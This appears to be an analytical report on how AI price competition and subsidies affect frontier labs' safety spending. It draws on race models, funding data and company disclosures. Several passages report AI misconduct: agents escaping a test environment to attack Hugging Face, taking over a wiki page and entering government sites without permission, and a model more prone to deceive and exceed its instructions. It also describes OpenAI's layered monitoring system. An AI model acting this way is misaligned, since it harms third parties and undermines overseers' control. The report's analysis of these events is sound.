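When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β* and raises it if *θ* is smaller. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is *θ* = 1. Suppose also that a developer has safety odds of 9, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and doubles both kinds of compute when the price falls. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7, or a 91% chance. If *θ* is 2, they fall to 6.4, or 86%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

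Jensen and colleagues do not estimate *θ* for real systems. They cite a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow. This suggests that *α* and *β* may be close, but it does not show how large the safety tax is. Their results come from a computer search over many combinations of values, not from a mathematical proof.

Cheap compute for a single developer has less predictable effects. A modest subsidy can reduce safety, but a very large one puts the recipient so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, which gives it room to be careful. When the safety tax is substantial, subsidising the stronger developer is better than subsidising the weaker one, because closing the gap would increase the pressure on both. If the tax is very high, the safest choice is to give no subsidy unless it is large enough to end the contest.

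Funding the more cautious developer does not reliably reduce risk either, because its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. Such funding consistently reduces risk only if the rival believes safety is far easier than it is and the winner alone can cause a disaster. The model also assumes that the value of winning is fixed and that no developer enters or leaves the race, so it cannot show what happens when a subsidy drives a rival out.

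### Subsidising prices and subsidising compute

Suppose investors give a developer $2 billion and a unit of compute costs $1 billion. If the money is for compute, the developer can buy two more units for research or safety. If it uses the money to sell access for $2 billion less than inference costs, its customers benefit and it has no extra compute for research. Microsoft's cheap compute for OpenAI is therefore the kind of subsidy that Jensen and colleagues modelled, but a loss-making subscription is not.

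Cheap access can slow research at first if the developer has no spare chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves customers, research and internal use. But Gan calculates that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts went to something other than serving paying customers.

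A price subsidy can also affect rivals by increasing demand for chips. If that makes compute more expensive for everyone, Jensen and colleagues' model predicts more safety when *θ* is high and less when it is low.

### Models from 2026

A developer's reward for finishing first is central to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, each lab chooses how much compute to put into capability research during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by one lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

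*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the labs' total potential earnings. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a rule set the same pace for every lab, a reduction of just 0.25% would justify delay, since no lab could gain a lead.

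The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

Profit-seeking firms can sometimes slow down without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Starting level with safety knowledge, the firms do at least as well by both keeping pace with it as by both racing when

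effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

In this model, *α* is how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* is how much its rival's progress lowers it. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.3 a year and *β* is 0.1, both firms do better under joint restraint once the hazard reaches 10% a year. Each firm may still be tempted to break away, so either racing or restraint can last at intermediate levels of hazard. Firms race at lower levels and do not race at higher ones. Patience and faster safety progress favour restraint.

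Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms, so more money from investors does not necessarily increase the risk. In a large enough market, firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them.

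### From low prices to the next model

Cheap access could still speed up the race through a feedback loop. Low prices attract users, a larger user base supports a higher valuation, and the higher valuation helps the developer raise capital to buy compute for its next model.

There is fairly good evidence that cheaper access attracts heavy users of coding tools. Codex grew when OpenAI became more generous with its usage limits, and Anthropic had earlier lost software developers as customers after tightening its own. But customers also switch for better models, and an AI company without spare chips cannot serve the extra demand that a price cut creates.

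Valuations have risen with revenue, as the funding rounds collected by Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, show.

| Round | Annual sales pace | Valuation | Capital raised or promised | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Over $5 billion | $183 billion | $13 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion | $30 billion | 8% |
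| OpenAI, March 2026 | About $24 billion | $852 billion | $122 billion | 14% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over $47 billion | $965 billion | $65 billion | 7% |

Anthropic raised five times as much in May 2026 as in September 2025 for about the same share of the company, so valuation strongly affects how much capital a developer can raise. At the May ratio of valuation to revenue, each extra $1 billion of annual revenue corresponded to about $20 billion of valuation, and selling 7% of that would raise $1.4 billion. That would cover losses of $500 million a year to win the revenue for more than two years.

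That works only if investors value subsidised sales as highly as profitable ones, and Peterson's calculations give them good reason not to. To justify the March valuation, OpenAI would need annual revenue of $1.32 trillion in ten years if it eventually kept 25% of revenue as cash, or $797 billion if it kept 40%. Doubling today's sales would lower the revenue needed by only 2% to 3%. About three-quarters of the valuation comes from cash flows after the tenth year. Users who join for a low price therefore support the valuation mainly if investors expect them to pay much more later.

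The last link, from capital to compute, is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI has projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report that Peterson cites, so it needs investors to pay for much of its compute. Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money by mid-2026, though having the money may have helped it win long-term contracts, since a supplier takes less risk with a customer that has plenty of cash.

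Anthropic's results also suggest that developers can race without pricing below cost, because a developer with high margins can fund faster development more dependably than one that sells at a loss.

### Commitments that require growth

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch. Of this, $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first year.

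After the first year, the payments due by the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, nearly three times its third-quarter rate, to keep compute and infrastructure spending at 58% of revenue, as it was in the third quarter. The company reportedly forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, but any new contracts would raise the amount it needs.

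Kahn quotes a warning from Anthropic's prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Anthropic must pay for its chips even when they are idle, so it could also gain from cutting prices. Suppose its chips could bring in $200 billion a year at current prices, but customers use only 60% of that capacity, for revenue of $120 billion. If a 25% price cut attracted enough demand to use the rest, revenue would rise to $150 billion while payments for compute stayed the same.

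A company with idle chips could use them for research instead of selling access cheaply. This would bring in no money immediately but could produce its next model sooner. Excess capacity can therefore lead to lower prices or a faster race. The company could also use the chips for safety research, but that would do less to cover their cost. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its range of forecasts, which makes a forced sale of capacity less likely.

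Competition to automate research adds to the pressure, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Automating research could therefore keep Anthropic from falling behind but also cause the safety problem it warns about. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing development so that safety work can catch up. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

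### Ways that cheap access could slow the race

A price war could slow the race between labs, but in Gan's race model it would do so only by shrinking the prize, the extra reward for winning, relative to the labs' total value. Reducing the prize from half of that value to a quarter lowers the share of compute the labs spend on capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If a price war instead reduced every lab's profits by the same proportion, the prize would remain the same fraction of total value and the labs would race just as fast.

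The 2026 price cuts did not clearly reduce that extra reward. OpenAI cut prices much further on its small models than on its most capable ones. If older and smaller models become cheap faster than the best ones do, developers have more reason to stay at the frontier.

Low prices could also drain weaker rivals of money, but this may make the race more dangerous before it makes it safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a behavioural experiment were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A rival that is short of money but still close to the leader could therefore make both of them less careful. If the rival falls far behind, the leader has more room for precautions, as in the Armstrong model with public capabilities.

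In Gan's model, consolidation substantially reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is 81% with four labs, 75% with three and 53% with two. However, most companies that have left the frontier were not among its leaders, and several well-funded developers remain. The model also does not account for the researchers and compute that a buyer can gain through an acquisition.

Wide use can reveal faults before models become more dangerous. If a fault appears once in 10 million conversations, a trial of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of finding it, but 100 million conversations should produce about ten cases. In a paper on compute, the economist Joshua Gans found that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. Wide use helps only with faults that people can notice and correct, however. A million ordinary users may never reveal how a model would behave if it were running a laboratory,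 and some faults could cause a disaster the first time they appear.

Releasing a model promptly also shows rivals what its developer can do. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a large lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and cannot respond to a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other fits developers that release models repeatedly. Their finding supports openness about capabilities, which does not require low prices.

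### What a binding minimum standard changes

A minimum standard is binding if it makes developers take more precautions than they would choose under competition. In the Armstrong model, when five teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.2. If a rule required at least 0.6, every team would choose exactly 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 40%. Every team would give up the same amount of speed, so none would lose its place in the race.

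If a rule covers developers' safety work but not their speed, they can offset part of its benefit by moving faster. Gan considers a rule that requires each lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. Development becomes less dangerous, so delay prevents less harm, and the labs raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to about 4% if the labs also faced a common limit on speed.

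A safety standard based on results could slow developers down. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer that has to keep its safety odds above a fixed level needs more safety compute as performance improves. If *α* is 0.5 and *θ* is 1, doubling performance requires four times as much safety compute. Cheap compute or new capital could still speed up the race but could no longer push safety below the required level. Regulators would have to measure whether developers meet that level, which is much harder than counting chips.

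A standard that binds only one developer reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and risk across the industry falls by 27% as much as it would under the rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, covers more companies. But it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

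How regulators enforce a standard also affects prices and adoption. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells to other businesses and can charge more for a safer model because it saves those businesses money. In the model, audits and fines increase safety investment but reduce profits, which may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but they need funding. Competition among the businesses that buy the model also generally increases safety investment, so competition does not weaken safety at every stage of the supply chain.

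## What AI companies spend on safety and what changes it

No major AI developer publishes a safety budget. The scattered evidence on staff, compute and delayed releases suggests that developers run short of chips and time for safety work before they run short of cash. It also suggests that accidents and new model abilities have changed their spending more visibly than prices have.

### What the companies disclose

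Anthropic's prospectus would be the natural place for a figure on safety spending, because Anthropic states on the cover that its public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Analysts and reporters have published the compute bill, cloud contracts and interest income from it, but no safety budget. It's unlikely that they all missed one, so the prospectus probably doesn't include it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI in the filing, along with its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that wants to attract shareholders has a reason to play down both.

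The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked developers how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI instead listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic and Meta named their teams, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

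Outside estimates of safety spending are rough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead counted publications, using a language model to judge from each title whether a paper or blog post was about safety. It then estimated how the safety share changed over time at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The sample had only 59 posts from OpenAI over ten years, and a short post counted as much as a project that took a team a year. Companies also choose what to publish, so the method is a better measure of what they show the public than of what they spend.

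Even if a developer published its safety budget, the figure would depend on what it counted as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. If a developer spends $300 million on that training and $100 million on security and tests for dangerous abilities, its safety budget is either $400 million or $100 million, depending on whether the training counts.

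The clearest figure connected with OpenAI comes from its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion within a year. That money is part of a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI risks. The foundation did not say how much of the $1 billion would go to each purpose, and none of it is a cost of developing OpenAI's models.

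### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's job was to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

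Tech Brew summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. That figure may not be directly comparable with the 20% pledge, which covered only the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's compute tripled every year, 20% of the original amount would have been about 8% of the total ten months later, still far more than the team reportedly received.

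OpenAI was losing money at the time, but Fortune's sources described a shortage of chips and accused the company of putting product launches ahead of safety. A larger profit margin might not have helped the safety team, because each chip would have earned more serving customers.

### What monitoring costs OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring of models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

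The system's small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and actions. If an alert suggests a serious breach, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. False alarms therefore use staff time as well as compute.

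eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster. That is too high even if OpenAI monitors everything the cluster does, because 100 chips of ordinary work would need 20 more for monitoring, or one-sixth of the combined total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute it monitors. If the answer were 10%, monitoring would take about 2% as much compute as OpenAI's other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, so 2% would be about 34,000 chips.

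This monitoring costs much more than Anthropic's latest filter for weapons-related requests because it follows an agent's whole course of action instead of looking for a narrow set of topics. The filter adds about 1% to inference compute. OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost of its monitoring belongs to internal research and that customers will not be charged for it. Applying the same monitoring to all customer use would cost OpenAI about 11 cents per dollar of revenue at its 2025 inference costs and cut its gross margin from 43% to about 32%. At Anthropic's inference margin of 85%, the cost would be 3 cents. A developer with thin margins would therefore find it much harder to extend this protection from internal use to customer use.

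But OpenAI expanded its monitoring while cutting prices. It reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, published the monitoring estimate on 18 August and cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol three days later. Three weeks of one company's behaviour is too little evidence to tell whether low prices reduce safety spending, but it does show that a developer with large losses can increase one kind of safety spending during a price war if an accident gives it reason to. The figures come from OpenAI, and no outside auditor has confirmed them.

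### Pauses in training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources towards safety at the same time. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

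OpenAI's 2025 accounts suggest an upper limit for the wasted compute. The company recorded $10.59 billion of payments to Microsoft as research that year, or about $400 million every two weeks. Even if all that compute had stood idle during the pause, the bill would have been about 2% of the year's operating loss. The actual waste was probably a much smaller share of OpenAI's spending, because the company could use many of the chips for other work. The greater harm to OpenAI was the lead that rivals might gain in those two weeks.

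The pause did not delay OpenAI's next top model for long. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have a "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules, and it released the model on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had given that rating. It also reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

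### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Astra was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

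GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra revenue a better model would have earned. It also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them, and Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives met President Trump. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and it had paused training of its most advanced models again the week before.

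The cancellation is still better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI gave up a release it had planned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI could relax those requirements if money became tighter or a rival moved ahead. Jackson credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

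On the day it cancelled the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The eventual aim is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. Developers would then have to schedule time for safety work in every training run, rather than only after something went wrong.

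### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 per run. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them in practice.

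Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, though nobody outside the company knows how much. Its revenue still more than doubled between the first and second quarters. The restriction may have cost less than it seems, because serving a large new model to everyone would have taken chips used to serve other customers.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some risky requests to a weaker model, so users with legitimate work, such as security researchers, got worse answers and had a reason to try a competitor. Such a safeguard can therefore reduce a developer's sales even if it uses almost no compute.

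Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under export-control rules, citing national security. Officials later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. A government order can delay a release regardless of the developer's profit margin, so these restrictions don't show how much the companies would have chosen to spend on safety.

### Resignations and shorter tests

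Some staff thought the companies were still doing too little. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk.

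Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early that month and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Both men's warnings carry weight because they worked inside the companies they criticised, but their reported complaints are about judgement and culture rather than budgets or prices. People who resign are also not a random sample of staff.

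There is more direct evidence that competition has shortened testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The people it interviewed blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible for tests that computers can run in parallel. Automation helps less when an expert has to spend weeks finding out what a model can do.

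The timing of a test matters as well as its length. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before many employees have access to it. The Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model, so testing that ended just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

### Rules that depend on competitors

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what precautions they will take as models become more dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the risk had changed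 and to announce any adjustment publicly.

The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when their models approach dangerous limits, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic added such a condition in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause, but only if many developers in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms each could verify, and no company has agreed to stop first.

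These conditions fit the race models, in which a company that slows down alone makes the industry only a little safer. They also let a company endorse a pause that it never expects to carry out. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September went further than its conditional pledges because it did not wait for others. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post that says the pauses put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and asks for common rules. Written frameworks are therefore an uncertain guide to spending, since a company may do less than it promised, as with the 20% pledge, or more.

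### Cash, chips, staff and time

Anthropic held $146.6 billion in liquidity in September 2026. Hiring 1,000 more safety researchers at $1 million each per year would cost $1 billion a year, or 0.7% of that amount. Anthropic also owes nearly $70 billion for compute and infrastructure within a year, but the extra staff would cost less than 2% of that. A lack of cash would limit Anthropic's safety work only if its growth stalled and the compute contracts used up its savings. OpenAI is more exposed to this risk because of its large losses.

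In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity. Safety experiments, new models and customers were all competing for the same scarce chips, and OpenAI chose to turn away flat-rate customers. The heaviest users among them probably cost it more than they pay.

Cheap subscriptions could reduce safety work even at a company with plenty of money, because they use chips that safety teams also need. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and sets aside 5,000 for safety. If a generous plan attracts enough use to fill another 10,000 chips, managers must take them from research, safety or better-paying customers, or rent more at short notice. No public record shows which of these OpenAI or Anthropic chose. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment research first when it shifted its work to more secure systems after the August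 pause, so safety is not always the lowest priority.

Higher spending cannot quickly increase the number of experienced safety researchers, and developers increasingly use their own models to do some of the work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning from the company's prospectus that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they perform. Anthropic also says in the filing that models have become better at hiding their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. A developer could therefore know less about how safe its models are even if it spends more on safety each year.

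Time is the hardest resource to buy, because if a test follows an agent through a three-week task, doubling the number of chips will not finish it in ten days. Low prices can make a company more willing to wait for the results, since thin margins reduce the profit it loses by waiting, but fear of a rival's next release can push the same company to hurry.

### Developers with different finances

The richest companies don't get the best safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that poor finances aren't the main cause of poor safety. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

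| Developer | Main source of money | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers, with large reserves from investors | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google's other businesses | C | C |
| Meta | Advertising | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Investors and customers | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Online shopping and cloud computing | D- | D- |
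| xAI | SpaceX and its investors | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's investment firm | D | F |
| Mistral | Investors and customers | Not graded | F |

Access to money isn't enough to earn a company a high safety grade. Google has much larger profits than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its laboratory ranked below Anthropic and got the same C as OpenAI, with a slightly lower score. Alibaba has other businesses and didn't get a high grade either. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is backed by SpaceX.

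However, the grades cannot isolate the effect of price. The indicators cover tests, rules and published research, but none measures spending directly. Experts also chose their own weights, and a company that does good safety work in private may score badly. Chinese developers could be especially likely to lose credit this way, since Z.ai was the only one to answer the survey. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of their views on safety, so Anthropic's high grade may reflect who works there rather than its margins.

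The developers also face different laws and customers. The institute attributes part of Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades to Chinese regulation, and notes that five developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The evidence also predates OpenAI's August changes and the main price cuts of July to November. OpenAI's grade fell before that price war began, so the cuts cannot have caused the drop.

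### Data that would permit a test

A useful test would need each developer's safety compute, safety staff and testing days for every quarter, together with its margins. A researcher could then estimate

safety share = company's usual level + industry-wide change that quarter + *b* × previous quarter's margin

Here the safety share is the percentage of total compute that goes to safety, and *b* measures how strongly that share responds to the margin. If *b* were 0.1, a fall of 20 percentage points in the margin would lower the safety share by 2 points, for example from 6% to 4%. Comparing each company with itself over time would remove the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as Anthropic's founding purpose, much as the studies of airlines and workplace injuries did.

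The margin would have to leave out safety costs. Otherwise a developer that added expensive monitoring would report a lower margin, and low margins could appear to increase safety spending. The researcher would also need to account for how dangerous each model is, since a more capable model brings in more revenue and requires more tests. Six developers over two years would provide only 48 observations, so one accident like the Hugging Face attack could dominate the result.

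The effect of low prices on safety spending is easier to isolate when a price cut affects one product more than another. OpenAI's July cuts, for example, covered Luna but not Sol. If OpenAI then reduced monitoring or testing for Luna but not for Sol, and neither model's risks had changed, the lower price would be the likely cause. OpenAI could check its own records and publish how much compute it used to monitor each model before and after the cuts.

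Outsiders can already follow a weaker indicator. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as data on revenue, staff and compute. A researcher could track the share of advertisements for safety jobs and see whether it falls after price cuts. One advertisement may fill ten posts or none, so the share would show what kinds of staff the companies are looking for, not how much they spend on safety.
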